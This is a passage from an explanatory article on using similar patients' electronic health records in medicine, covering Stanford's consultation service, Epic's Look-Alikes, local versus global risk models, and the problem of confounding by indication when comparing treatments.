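| Heavy protein loss for over 60 days | 7 of 23 | 3 of 75 | 14.7 |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 | 5 of 90 | 11.8 |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 | 4 of 47 | 1.0 |

The numbers are small, and a standard confidence interval for five clots in eight children runs from about 31% to 86%. The published ratios also don't quite match the counts. For protein loss, 7 of 23 against 3 of 75 gives a ratio of 7.6, about half the published figure. Missing data might explain the gap, but the article doesn't explain it. Either way, the risk for a child like this one looked high, and the doctors gave her an anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission. She did not develop a clot, and the drug did not harm her.

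The search could not show that the drug was the right choice, and Frankovich and her co-authors admit that they may never know. They counted clots, but not how many children bled on anticoagulants or how many clots the drugs prevented. The table can also mislead. Its relative risk of 1.0 for antibodies doesn't mean that the antibodies are harmless, because the hospital gave aspirin, which reduces clotting, to every child who had them.

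In *Big Data Not A Cure-All In Medicine* (Standen, 2015), Frankovich said that the doctors had stopped doing such searches. The hospital worried about badly chosen search terms, bugs in the search engine and errors in the records. Frankovich agreed that the searches were too risky without a proper system.

### From a green button to a team of experts

Longhurst, Harrington and Shah had proposed such a system in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014). The button would sit inside the EHR. Stanford Medicine's *On the button* (2016) explains the idea with an imaginary patient called Vera, a 55-year-old woman of Vietnamese descent who has asthma and high blood pressure. Her doctor would press the button, without typing anything, and within minutes see how 25, 100 or 1,000 very similar patients had fared on each blood pressure drug. If there were too few, the software could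 suggest giving the two leading treatments to alternate patients, so that later doctors would have something to go on. (Strict alternation is weaker than randomisation, because doctors can foresee which treatment comes next.)

Doctors emailed their questions to the service that Stanford opened in 2017. A physician trained in informatics interviewed each doctor to settle which patients, treatments, outcome and period the question covered. A data specialist turned the answers into rules and searched the records, a data scientist did the statistics, and the team explained its written report to the doctor in person. Gombar and colleagues thought that fully automatic answers would be unreliable because records are incomplete and biased, and that experts therefore had to define the patients and check the analysis.

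The team used similarity scores only after applying the rules. To compare two treatments, they paired patients who had received different ones. One method used the Mahalanobis distance on age, sex, length of record and year of entry, with a limit on how far apart a pair could be. Another used a propensity score, the probability of receiving one treatment rather than the other, estimated from the patient's earlier record. The reports included results from both methods.

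*Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 100 requests, from 53 users. The team completed 83 of them. The rest failed for reasons such as missing data or too few matching patients, even though the team could search 3.1 million Stanford records and two sets of insurance claims, covering 124 million and 53 million people. The median turnaround was five days, and 86% of reports took ten days or less. Five days would have been too slow for the girl with lupus, though the team returned 19 reports within 48 hours.

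Doctors said that ten of the 83 reports changed patient care. A report counted if the doctor said at the final meeting that they would use it to treat the patient or a similar one in future, so the figure partly reflects intentions. It also includes changes to hospital practice. In one case, the team found that the hospital's threshold for procalcitonin, a blood marker, did not predict whether a blood culture would find bacteria, and the hospital stopped using the marker for that purpose.

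None of the ten came from the 34 requests about the outcomes of drugs or other treatments, which were closest to Vera's case. Fifty-two of the reports guided further research, and 27 had no clear effect.

One of the ten concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, a disorder of several nerves that is rare in children. The team summarised the records of 118 patients of a similar age, who had received steroids, antibiotics, painkillers and other treatments. Based on this summary and further tests, the doctors treated the illness as the aftermath of a virus, and the child improved on steroids. The paper reports only which treatments those patients received, not which ones worked, but Armitage (2021), in *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments*, presents the similar cases as showing that steroids work. Armitage also gives the usual wait as 72 hours,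 rather than five days.

Callahan and colleagues estimate that each consultation would cost about $550. They assume 20 consultations a week all year, but the pilot had handled 150 in total by late 2019, fewer than two a week.

### How often the service was wrong

The team first tested its methods on eight made-up datasets in which they knew whether a treatment worked, and the software gave the right answer for all eight. They then ran the service's analysis on real records, using pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier researchers had judged to be unrelated, such as a drug and a side effect it doesn't cause. Any significant effect for these pairs was a false alarm. The analysis produced false alarms for 27 of 137 pairs (20%) in one collection and 7 of 42 (17%) in another. With the usual significance threshold, the rate should be about 5%.

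Callahan (2019) gave a range of 13% to 22% for "false discoveries" in a set of slides, *The Green Button Project*. The term is misleading because the figure is the false alarm rate, the share of ineffective treatments that seem to have an effect. A doctor with a positive report wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which also depends on how many treatments really have effects. Suppose doctors ask about 100 treatments, the false alarm rate is 20%, and the analysis detects 80% of real effects. If 50 of the treatments have real effects, the service will find 40 of them and raise 10 false alarms, so one positive report in five is wrong. If only 10 have real effects, it will find 8 and raise 18 false alarms, so most positive reports are wrong.

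The team also repeated its treatment comparisons in other datasets. Two datasets agreed if both showed a significant effect in the same direction or if neither showed one. Stanford's records agreed with one set of insurance claims on 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) and with another on 39 of 53 (74%). Callahan and colleagues compare these rates with those for randomised trials, which agree with each other 67% to 87% of the time. The service is near the bottom of that range. Agreement doesn't prove that a result is right. If doctors everywhere give a drug to their sickest patients, the drug may look harmful in every dataset. According to the slides, different ways of matching patients agreed 79% of the time, but that figure is not in the 2021 paper.

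Nobody has yet shown that the service improves patients' outcomes. Callahan and colleagues call for studies at several hospitals to test this, and note that the doctors who chose to use the service may have been inclined to like it. Stanford has since licensed the technology to Atropos Health, a company that sells consultations to other hospitals.

### Epic's Cosmos and Look-Alikes

Stanford's 3.1 million records are few compared with those in Cosmos, a database run by Epic, a large American maker of EHR software. Health systems that use Epic can contribute their patients' records with names and other identifying details removed. According to Epic's *Cosmos* page, the database covered 310 million patients, 2,346 hospitals and about 52,400 clinics in 2026. In 2022, when it held records for about 140 million patients, researchers used it to study more than 50 million people in *Phenotypic prevalence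 of obesity and metabolic syndrome*. They counted the patients who met stated criteria, so their cohorts were defined by rules.

Look-Alikes is a tool for doctors that searches Cosmos for patients with similar symptoms or the same rare condition. It then puts the doctor in touch with whoever treated them. Epic launched it in August 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic does clinical informatics*. (Another Epic tool, Best Care Choices, shows how similar patients responded to treatments, which raises the problem of confounding by indication, covered later.)

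Allegheny Health Network's *AHN Becomes First Health Network in Western Pennsylvania to Utilize New Data* (2024) describes how doctors use Look-Alikes. A doctor enters the patient's unusual symptoms, allergies and basic details such as age. If nothing matches, the software suggests similar searches that might. Doctors can also tag their own diagnosed patients so that other doctors can find them. At the time, the tool covered 37 of the several thousand rare diseases.

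It's hard to say how well any of this works. Epic's page does not describe how Look-Alikes matches patients, and there seems to be no published independent evaluation. A search can come back empty, which suggests that the tool uses rules or a minimum score rather than always returning the nearest patients, but a doctor can't tell which of the two it uses. Epic's page also does not give the number of doctors who use the tool. Cosmos is still spreading, and the University of Ottawa announced that hospitals there would get it, including Look-Alikes, starting in November 2025.

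A bad match probably does less harm when it puts two doctors in touch than when it goes into a table of outcomes. The doctors can work out in a few minutes that their patients have different diseases. A doctor reading a table that shows 70% of "similar" patients improved on a drug has nobody to point out the mistake.

### Recruiting for trials and finding missed cases

Recruiting for a clinical trial involves much the same search, but for current patients rather than past ones. HIT Consultant (2022) describes an Epic programme that sends clinics ready-made Cosmos searches, so they can check whether they have enough suitable patients before joining a trial. The programme also aims to alert doctors when one of their patients might qualify.

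Trials have strict entry criteria, so a similarity score can only produce a shortlist. A search for patients like those in a heart failure trial could rank a woman with lupus near the top because she resembles them in almost every other respect, even though the trial excludes people with lupus. Similarity is more useful when the records don't contain the code that a rule-based search would look for, as with patients who have an undiagnosed disease.

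Arrúe, Maeztu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Rare Disease detection across multiple pathologies and sites using Generative AI*, tested a search of this second kind. It was meant to shorten delays in diagnosis, not to recruit for a trial, but it gives an idea of how much checking a ranked list requires. The researchers made embeddings of patients' histories, removed references to the target diseases, and searched 72,611 people with chronic kidney disease for those who resembled a few confirmed cases. These are the results for three inherited diseases:

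| Disease | Share of known cases found | Patients to check for each true case |
|---|---|---|
| Alport syndrome | 85.7% | 27 |
| Fabry disease | 81.6% | 32 |
| Primary hyperoxaluria | 84.6% | 140 |

For Fabry disease, the search found 53 cases, one for every 32 people on the list, compared with one for roughly every 1,100 people with kidney disease checked at random. That is a big improvement, but 31 of every 32 people on the list did not have a Fabry diagnosis. A stricter cut-off would shorten the list but miss more cases, and the right balance depends on whether the next step is a cheap blood test or a long interview about joining a trial.

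According to the poster's headline, the search found more than 84% of cases for every disease, but the poster's own figure for Fabry disease contradicts this. The figure for primary hyperoxaluria is based on fewer than 20 patients. Doctors had already diagnosed all the patients counted as found, and these patients' records may reveal more about the disease than those of undiagnosed patients. A drug that doctors prescribe only for Fabry disease would also reveal the diagnosis, like metformin in the Boston test.

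### The privacy of matched patients

Removing names protects patients less when their diseases are rare. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million, so a database of 310 million people has about 310 cases. Suppose also that the only identifying details in a matched record are the patient's sex, age to the nearest decade and American state, which have about 800 possible combinations. With the cases spread evenly, roughly two-thirds of these patients would have a combination that no other patient shared. Anyone who knew that such a person had the disease could recognise their record and read the rest of it.

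Together, the published accounts of the girl with lupus give her age, sex, home city, hospital and several diagnoses. None of them names her, but people who knew her at the time could probably identify her from these details combined.

The Stanford service gave doctors summaries of a whole cohort, which is safer for privacy than showing one patient's timeline. Look-Alikes can't do the same because it is meant to lead to a conversation about particular patients. WisPolitics reported in 2022 that Epic lets a doctor contact the other patient's doctor without learning who the patient is. The search therefore doesn't reveal the patient's name, but the records must still be linked in some way to the treating doctor, and privacy also depends on what the two doctors tell each other.

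According to the 2014 green button proposal, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, might need revision before doctors could use other patients' data like this. Hospitals were also wary of sharing records because a leak can be expensive and embarrassing. Shah suggested that a hospital instead send others a description of the patients it was looking for, such as middle-aged women of Vietnamese descent with asthma and high blood pressure. The other hospitals would search their own databases and return only statistics.

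This works well for common conditions. For a rare condition, a hospital may have only one matching patient, and a summary of that patient's treatment and outcome is effectively their record. Hospitals can refuse to report on groups smaller than ten, for example, but under that rule the girl with lupus would have got no answer about pancreatitis, because only eight children in the database had had it.

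## Predicting what will happen to a patient

Software can predict what will happen to the index patient by counting the neighbours' outcomes or by fitting a statistical model, called a local model, to the neighbours' data alone.

A common choice for a local model is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n$$

Here $p$ is the patient's risk, each $x$ is an item in the record, and the software chooses the weights $b$ to fit the neighbours' outcomes. A global model can use the same formula, but its weights come from everyone in the database.

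A local model can correct for differences that remain between the index patient and the neighbours. Suppose the woman with lupus is 62, her neighbours are 58 on average, and 10% of them died. Counting the deaths puts her risk at 10%. If the risk among the neighbours rises by about one percentage point with each year of age, a local model puts hers at about 14%. But the model has to estimate a weight for every item, which takes far more neighbours than counting does.

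### Close neighbours or many neighbours

A prediction from a few neighbours depends heavily on chance. If 3 of the woman's 20 nearest neighbours died within a year, her estimated risk is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 36%. With 15 deaths among 100 neighbours, the interval narrows to about 9% to 23%, and with 150 among 1,000, to about 13% to 17%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many patients.

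These intervals account only for chance, not for differences in risk between the woman and her neighbours, and a larger group has to include people who are less like her. Suppose that she and her 20 closest neighbours have a true risk of 15%. The next 80 are healthier, so the average risk is 11% among the closest 100, and it falls to 8% among the closest 1,000. The table shows the resulting errors in percentage points. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two.

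| Neighbours | Error from including healthier people | Typical error from luck | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.9 | 7.1 |

The middle group gives the best prediction here, even though 80 of its 100 members have a lower risk than she does. In a real database nobody knows the true risks, so researchers try several group sizes and see which gives the best predictions.

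Comparing patients on many items makes close neighbours harder to find. In *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation*, Behrens, Stolz and colleagues (2026) describe this as the curse of dimensionality, in which patients become so thinly spread that they are all about equally far apart. If ten items were independent and evenly spread, a box holding 1% of the patients would cover 63% of the range of every item. With 76 items, the number in the researchers' data, it would cover 94%. Real measurements share a lot of information, which makes the problem less severe, but the researchers still used an autoencoder to compress their 76 items to four before looking for neighbours.

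### A test on 17,152 intensive-care stays

Lee, Maslove and Dubin (2015), in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data*, ran one of the two direct comparisons counted in Sharafoddini and colleagues' review. Lee's team used records from a Boston hospital to predict death within 30 days of discharge, which happened after 15.1% of stays. The records held 76 items, mostly from the first day in intensive care, such as the lowest and highest heart rate in each six-hour period.

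The researchers scaled every measurement to between −1 and 1 and compared stays by cosine similarity. For categories such as admission type, a match added 1 to the numerator of the cosine formula and a mismatch subtracted 1. They divided the stays into ten parts and predicted outcomes in each part using the most similar stays from the other nine.

When the researchers made predictions by counting deaths among neighbours, they found the expected trade-off: the AUROC rose from 0.759 with 10 neighbours to a peak of 0.797 with 100, then fell to 0.779 with 500. They also tried logistic regression and decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of questions, such as whether their blood pressure is below a certain level.

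| Method | Best number of neighbours | AUROC with that number | AUROC with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting deaths | 100 | 0.797 | 0.5 (same risk for all) |
| Decision tree | 2,000 | 0.753 | 0.691 |
| Logistic regression | 6,000 | 0.830 | 0.810 |

Regression fitted to similar patients beat regression fitted to all patients, which supports the case for similarity. But counting deaths among the 100 most similar patients was less accurate than regression fitted to all patients, and the gap was wider on AUPRC (0.390 against 0.447) than on AUROC. A hospital that already used a regression model would have lost accuracy by switching to counting. Counting did beat two established severity scores, SAPS (AUROC 0.658) and SOFA (0.633), but each of those reduces a patient's first day to a single number.

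The best local regression also used 6,000 neighbours, about 38% of the available patients, which is a much larger group than a doctor would mean by "patients like mine". Regression could not use fewer than 5,000, because smaller groups sometimes had no examples of a category and the software couldn't estimate that category's weight. Some of the benefit may come from leaving out very unusual patients rather than from finding close matches. With decision trees, dropping only the 649 least similar patients produced about a third of the total gain.

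Lee and colleagues chose the best group size using the same ten parts of the data that they used to report its accuracy. This favours the local models, because the best of a dozen results is usually partly due to luck. The effect is probably small for regression, since every size from 5,000 to 8,000 gave an AUROC between 0.828 and 0.830. However, the improvement in AUPRC, from 0.447 with global regression to 0.474 with local regression, was not statistically significant.

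Other choices make the results less representative of real use. The researchers dropped the 41% of stays with incomplete records, a source of bias that a later section covers. They treated each stay as a separate patient, so a patient's nearest neighbour could be the same person on a later visit. One of the items was the main diagnosis code, which American hospitals normally assign after discharge, so software could not have used it on the first day.

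### Using a lasso to set the weights

In that study, an item that had nothing to do with survival could affect the choice of neighbours as much as one that did. Kim and Dubin try to fix this by giving each item a weight $w_i$ in the cosine formula:

$$\cos_w(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i y_i^2}}$$

The weights come from a lasso, a kind of regression that adds a penalty for every unit of weight it uses. An item keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The method has three refinements:

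- Each item enters the regression along with transformed versions, such as its square, in case its effect on risk is curved. The lasso keeps or drops all the versions of an item together.
- The penalty is lighter for items that looked important in a first round of fitting.
- Afterwards, the software can refit the surviving items with a smaller penalty or none, because the penalty shrinks useful weights too.

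An item's importance is the square root of the sum of its squared regression weights. Dividing this by the total importance of all items gives the item's final weight, $w_i$. Suppose hospital admissions and their square get regression weights of 0.9 and 1.2, breathlessness and its square get 0.3 and 0.4, and kidney disease gets zero. The importances are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the final weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

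In the first section's example, patient B was closer to patient A than patient C was by plain cosine similarity, although C had the same admissions and breathlessness as A. With these weights, C's similarity to A rises from 0.745 to 1, and B's falls from 0.894 to 0.756. C is now the closer match because the lasso gave C's kidney disease zero weight in predicting the outcome. If kidney disease had been given the largest weight, B would have remained the closer match.

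Kim and Dubin fitted local logistic regressions to the neighbours chosen using each score. They measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, which is the average gap between the predicted risks and the rates observed at those risks. A lower index means better calibration.

| Data | Measure | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10% had the outcome | AUPRC | 0.633 | 0.776 |
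| | Calibration gap | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| Simulated, 50% had the outcome | AUROC | 0.879 | 0.942 |
| | Calibration gap | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| Real intensive-care patients | AUPRC | 0.4562 | 0.4648 |
| | Calibration gap | 0.0195 | 0.0196 |

The weights greatly improved discrimination in the simulations but barely changed it in real patients. In the real patients, the 95% interval for AUPRC was 0.360 to 0.560 with plain cosine similarity and 0.363 to 0.563 with the weights, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

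The simulations suited the new method. Half of the 20 simulated items had no connection to the outcome, so the lasso had many to remove. The real data had only about a dozen items, including a severity score designed to predict death, so there was probably much less to gain from removing any. The researchers also chose the share of patients to use (60% in the first simulation) because it suited the weighted score, then tested the other scores with the same share.

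The simulated risks also depended on the square and the exponential of some items, while the final regressions included only the items themselves. Local models can partly make up for this, just as a series of short straight lines can follow a curve. But a global model that includes the squares and exponentials can fit the curves without using neighbours. The lasso used to set the weights was such a model, so its predictions were an obvious comparison, but the paper doesn't include them.

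### When a clinician reads the number as a risk

In the first simulation, the weighted score ranked patients much better, but its predicted risks were off by 5.7 percentage points on average, which is a large error when the average risk is 10%.

Whether a model must predict risks accurately or only rank patients correctly depends on the decision. If a ward wants to give its ten monitored beds to the ten sickest patients, a correct ranking is enough. But suppose a doctor sends home anyone whose predicted risk of dying is below 5%. If the model predicts 4% for a group whose true risk is 10%, about 10 in every 100 of them will die, instead of the 4 the doctor expected. A family deciding whether to continue intensive care also needs an accurate prediction, because they are told only one patient's risk, not how it ranks against others.

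Risks estimated from small groups tend to be too extreme. If a patient and 20 neighbours all have a true risk of death of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the neighbours died, in which case counting gives the patient a risk of 0%. Local regressions can have a milder form of the problem. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* measures it with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For intensive-care patients with heart and circulatory disease, the slope was 0.80 when the model used the closest 20.5% of patients and 0.91 when it used everyone. With an average risk of about 10%, a slope of 0.80 means that patients with a predicted risk of 60% have a true risk of about 50%.

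Developers can often correct such errors by recalibrating, which means comparing predictions with outcomes in a separate group of patients and adjusting later predictions to match. A simple adjustment keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it doesn't reduce discrimination. Kim and Dubin plan to test this. Lee and colleagues reported only AUROC and AUPRC, so readers can't tell whether their predicted risks were accurate.

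Another approach is to take calibration into account when choosing the number of neighbours. Krikella and Dubin (2026), in *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model*, choose the group size that minimises

$$L=\alpha\,C+(1-\alpha)\,D$$

where $C$ measures poor calibration, $D$ measures poor discrimination, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much calibration counts. A hospital that wants to rank patients can choose a low $\alpha$, and one that wants to quote risks to families can choose a high one. Based on simulations, the paper recommends trying groups of between 20% and 70% of the available patients.

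### Do local models beat global ones?

In all 12 of Krikella and Dubin's simulated datasets, discrimination got worse as the groups of similar patients grew, except among the very smallest groups. Each dataset mixed two kinds of patients whose risks generally followed different rules. In one published example, a predictor that strongly lowered the risk for the first kind raised it just as strongly for the second. A simple global regression averages the two rules, while a local model can be fitted mostly to patients of the same kind as the one being assessed. The simulations therefore show that local models help when there are hidden kinds of patients like these, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

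The results from real patients are much less clear. In both this paper and their earlier one on joint optimisation, Krikella and Dubin predicted deaths among patients with circulatory disease in the same American intensive-care database.

| Paper | Closest patients used | AUPRC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20.5% | 0.520 | 0.020 |
| Earlier | 53.4% | 0.518 | 0.014 |
| Earlier | All | 0.509 | 0.012 |
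| 2026 | 20% | 0.441 | 0.013 |
| 2026 | 49% | 0.481 | 0.016 |
| 2026 | All | 0.478 | 0.016 |

The smallest group gave the best discrimination and the worst calibration in the earlier paper, and the reverse in the later one. Each AUPRC has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06, so both patterns may be noise. Neither paper gives a hospital much reason to replace a global regression with a local one, especially since a local model has to be refitted for every patient. Krikella and Dubin say their method is still too slow for intensive care, where doctors have to decide quickly.

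The earlier paper also used simulated data to test whether the closest members of a group should count for more. It compared equal weights, heavier weights for the closest patients, and deliberately backwards weights that favoured the least similar. Within a large group, the choice of weights made a negligible difference, which casts doubt on the idea that the most similar patients are the most informative.

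*Patient-Specific Predictive Modeling Using Random Forests* (Lee, 2017) used the same 17,152 Boston stays to test a stronger global model than logistic regression, a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Trained on all the patients, the forest had an AUROC of 0.839, higher than any of the similarity-based models from 2015, and an AUPRC of 0.505, compared with 0.474 for the best of them, even though it did not use the main diagnosis code. Training the forest only on similar patients did not improve its performance.

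This makes sense because a random forest already treats different patients differently. For example, a tree might first divide patients by kidney function and then use age only for those with weak kidneys. Each tree bases its prediction on the past patients who followed the same branches as the index patient, so the forest already selects similar patients, using the items that predict the outcome. Lee also used forests to measure similarity, by counting how often two patients ended up in the same final group. When predictions were made by counting deaths among a patient's neighbours, choosing the neighbours this way raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.797 to 0.801.

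Kim and Dubin say that their local regressions using weighted cosine similarity outperformed a random forest trained on all patients, but they give no figures for this comparison. Lee's result is therefore better evidence, although it comes from one hospital and an old dataset.

The 2024 review of 27 studies similarly found the clearest gains in studies that combined local models with other techniques, often a trained distance. Studies that changed only the group size or model type did not consistently beat competing methods, and the review called for rigorous comparisons with such methods. Many of the studies also described local models as easier for doctors to understand, but none tested this. The review found no reports of successful use in clinical practice.

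Local models may be more useful for finding the patients for whom a global model predicts poorly. Behrens and colleagues fitted both kinds to 173 patients with COPD to predict a questionnaire score for how much the disease affected their lives, and kept another 44 for testing. The global model suited most patients, but in two groups, of 30 and 20 people, the score seemed to be related to the predictors in different ways. In the second group, for example, the amount of air in the chest had a different relationship to the score. Local models reduced the typical error by about 2 points on the 100-point scale in the first group and 3 in the second, compared with about 1 point for everyone else.

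Some of that improvement was automatic, because the researchers measured it on the same patients they had used to fit the models, and each patient's own score had the most weight in their local model. Each group contained only six of the 44 test patients. A conventional global regression that allowed measurements to interact also detected some of the differences behind the first group, but it missed those behind the second. Fitting local models is a reasonable way to look for gaps in a global model, though a hospital would need many more patients to confirm them.

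The Norwegian back-surgery tool combines a global model with a search for similar patients. The model, XGBoost, adds together the outputs of many small decision trees to predict a patient's disability score a year after the operation. Joakimsen and colleagues found that its predictions were off by an average of about 11 points out of 100 for a slipped disc and 12 for a narrowed spinal canal. The model explained only 27% and 31% of the variation between patients, respectively, so two people with the same prediction can have very different results. The tool therefore retrieves the outcomes of the 50 most similar patients, so a surgeon can show someone with a good predicted score how many of them ended up worse.

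## Choosing a treatment from similar patients' outcomes

A doctor who knows that about 14% of patients like the woman with lupus die within a year still doesn't know whether to add the heart drug. The tempting next step is to split those similar patients by treatment and see which group did better. Written out, the argument is:

1. These past patients resemble the index patient.
2. Among them, those who took drug A did better than those who took drug B.
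3. So A would be better than B for the index patient.

Choosing between treatments A and B from similar patients' outcomes also assumes that the patients who took A and those who took B had the same prospects before they started. A similarity score can't guarantee this, because it compares each past patient with the index patient only on the items it includes. If doctors gave B mainly to less ill patients and the score leaves out how ill they were, both groups can score highly and B will look better than it is.

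Some reasons for prescribing a treatment don't bias the comparison of outcomes. If one doctor prescribes A out of habit, a colleague prescribes B out of habit, and both see the same kinds of patients, those patients get A or B almost at random. Reasons that also affect the outcome, such as the severity of the disease, distort the comparison. This is called confounding by indication (an "indication" is a reason to give a treatment). The comparison is valid only if the similarity score accounts for every reason for prescribing that also affects the outcome.

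### A hundred similar patients

Suppose the software finds 100 past patients who closely match the index patient on age, sex, diagnoses and current drugs. Each took either A or B. The records contain a code for the disease but not its severity, so the score leaves severity out. The doctors who treated these patients could see how ill they were and mostly reserved A for severe cases.

| Patients | Deaths on A | Deaths on B |
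|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 18 of 45 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 15 (7%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| Everyone | 19 of 60 (32%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |

A has the lower death rate in both severe and mild cases, but B has the much lower rate overall. This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens here because three-quarters of the patients on A were severe cases, compared with one in eight of those on B. A doctor using the software would see only the bottom row and choose B. If the groups differed only in severity, that would be the wrong choice for any index patient, mild or severe.

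A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't fix this, since the 20 closest matches on age, sex, diagnoses and drugs could have the same mix of severe and mild cases. A bigger database would make it worse, because the wrong answer would look certain. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from about −2 to 31 points, so a careful doctor might disregard the gap. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval runs from 12.5 to 15.8 points.

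### Adjusting for the doctors' choices

If the database does record severity, the software can compare A with B among patients as ill as the index patient. But when doctors have dozens of reasons for their choices, few patients will match on all of them. Researchers can then use propensity scores, as the Stanford service did, to combine the recorded reasons into a single probability of receiving A. In the example, 45 of the 50 severe cases received A, so their propensity score is 0.9. For the mild cases, it is 15 out of 50, or 0.3.

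Researchers can pair patients who have similar scores but took different drugs, or they can weight each patient by one divided by the probability of receiving the treatment that patient got. A severe case on B then counts ten times, because only one severe case in ten received B. With these weights, the estimated death rate would have been 23% if all 100 patients had taken A and 36% if all had taken B, so the comparison now correctly favours A.

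But the three severe cases who died on B account for 30 of the estimated 36 deaths after weighting. If two of them had survived, the weighted rate for B would have been 16%, and B would have looked better than A.

Researchers therefore also check for overlap, meaning that patients like the index patient received both treatments. If no severe case had received B, weighting could not make up for the missing patients. A regression model would still produce an estimate, but it would depend on an assumption about how B works in severe cases, such as that it works as well as in mild ones. This problem could easily arise for the woman with lupus. If doctors avoided the drug in people with kidneys as weak as hers, nearly all the "similar" patients who took it will have had healthier kidneys, and the software should report that it can't make the comparison.

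Timing can also cause mistakes. Suppose a researcher counts people as treated with A only if they took it for six months, but follows them from the first prescription. Nobody in that group can have died in the first six months, so A appears to protect people early on even if it does nothing. Target-trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. The researcher first describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and what it would measure. The researcher then selects and analyses past records to imitate that trial as closely as possible. In a trial, patients join a treatment group on the first day, so those who stop the drug or die early still count in that group.

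*A framework to build similarity-based cohorts for personalized treatment advice* (Wirbka, Haefeli and Meid, 2020) presents SimBaCo, a free software package that applies part of this approach to insurance claims. The paper gives the example of two women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, who need a drug to prevent clots. The software found 3,513 people with the condition who were starting dabigatran or rivaroxaban for the first time and had at least a year of earlier records. For each woman, it kept the 351 most similar people and compared their survival on the two drugs. The results for the two women were very different.

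But all these patients were simulated, and the simulation assigned their drugs at random. Wirbka and colleagues say this rules out confounding by indication. They suggest that users could add propensity scores at an intermediate step, but they didn't need to in their example. They also didn't compare the survival results with the drug effects they had programmed into the simulation, which would have shown whether the method picked the right drug for each woman.

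No adjustment can account for a reason for choosing a treatment that nobody recorded. If the database has no measure of severity, every patient in the earlier example has a propensity score of 0.6, and weighting leaves the death rates at 32% and 18%. Wirbka and colleagues point out that claims data usually contain no laboratory results, so the severity of a disease is often hard or impossible to determine. Hospital records are better, but they can still omit that a patient looked frail or had told the doctor they wouldn't take a drug twice a day. The Stanford service had a high rate of false alarms even after this kind of matching.

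### Precision cohorts in Massachusetts

The most ambitious published attempt to compare treatments this way came from IBM and Atrius Health, a group of clinics in eastern Massachusetts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Atrius Health, IBM Watson Health to develop decision support for primary care* reported that they had agreed to build a tool that would show how similar people had fared under various treatments. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics*, by Ng and colleagues, describes the result. An earlier section covered the tool's trained distance, but its treatment comparison raises separate problems.

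The researchers identified what they called decision points, visits by patients whose blood pressure, blood sugar or cholesterol was too high. One patient could have many. For each one, the researchers recorded whether the doctor changed the patient's drugs and whether the condition was under control at the next measurement.

| | High blood pressure | Type 2 diabetes | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
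| Patients | 157,942 | 24,373 | 63,510 |
| Decision points | 733,300 | 171,203 | 561,971 |
| What "controlled" meant | Below 140/90 | HbA1c below 7% | LDL of 130 mg/dl or less |
| Doctor left the drugs unchanged | 81% | 85% | 94% |
| Software found a significantly better option | 75% | 74% | 85% |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, and LDL is the cholesterol that raises the risk of heart disease.

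For each index patient, the software first kept only decision points that matched the patient's current drugs and a few other key items. It then ranked these by the trained distance and kept the closest. In one example, the first step cut about 733,000 decision points to 130,000, and the second cut them to 15,000. The software then grouped the 15,000 by what the doctor did next and compared the share of each group that came under control.

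To address confounding, Ng and colleagues went through treatment guidelines to find the patient characteristics that influence prescribing. They also measured how well patients whose drugs changed were balanced with patients whose drugs didn't, by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. In the example, the result was below 0.03. If ages in the group had a standard deviation of 12 years, 0.03 would be a difference of about four months.

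This check puts every change of treatment into one group, so it can miss differences between patients who received different treatments. Suppose that patients who added one drug were 70 on average, patients who added another were 50, and patients with no change were 60. If equal numbers added each drug, the average age would be 60 both for patients who changed treatment and for those who didn't, but age would badly confound a comparison between the drugs. The check also covers only recorded characteristics.

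The process for choosing variables could also have dropped some that mattered. Apart from those used as exact filters, variables had to predict the outcome consistently to stay in the similarity model. A variable that strongly influences prescribing but only weakly predicts the outcome could fail that test, and leaving it out could still bias the comparison. In the final review, the researchers also considered whether a doctor could modify each variable. That criterion makes more sense for choosing what to treat than for identifying possible confounders, which can include things nobody can modify, such as a patient's age or family history.

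### What the 75% means

The figures of 75%, 74% and 85% are the shares of cases in which at least one change of drugs had a significantly higher rate of control than no change. They don't show that doctors usually choose the wrong treatment. The share was highest among patients who weren't taking any drug for the condition. For many of them, the software had found that starting a blood pressure drug works better than not starting one, which the guidelines already say.

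"Controlled" is also a narrow measure of success. A fall in blood pressure from 142 to 138 counts as a success and a fall from 190 to 145 as a failure, although the second patient probably gained far more. The comparison also leaves out side effects, strokes and deaths. The researchers chose these measures because they are linked to more serious outcomes, but two drugs that lower blood pressure equally can differ in their other effects.

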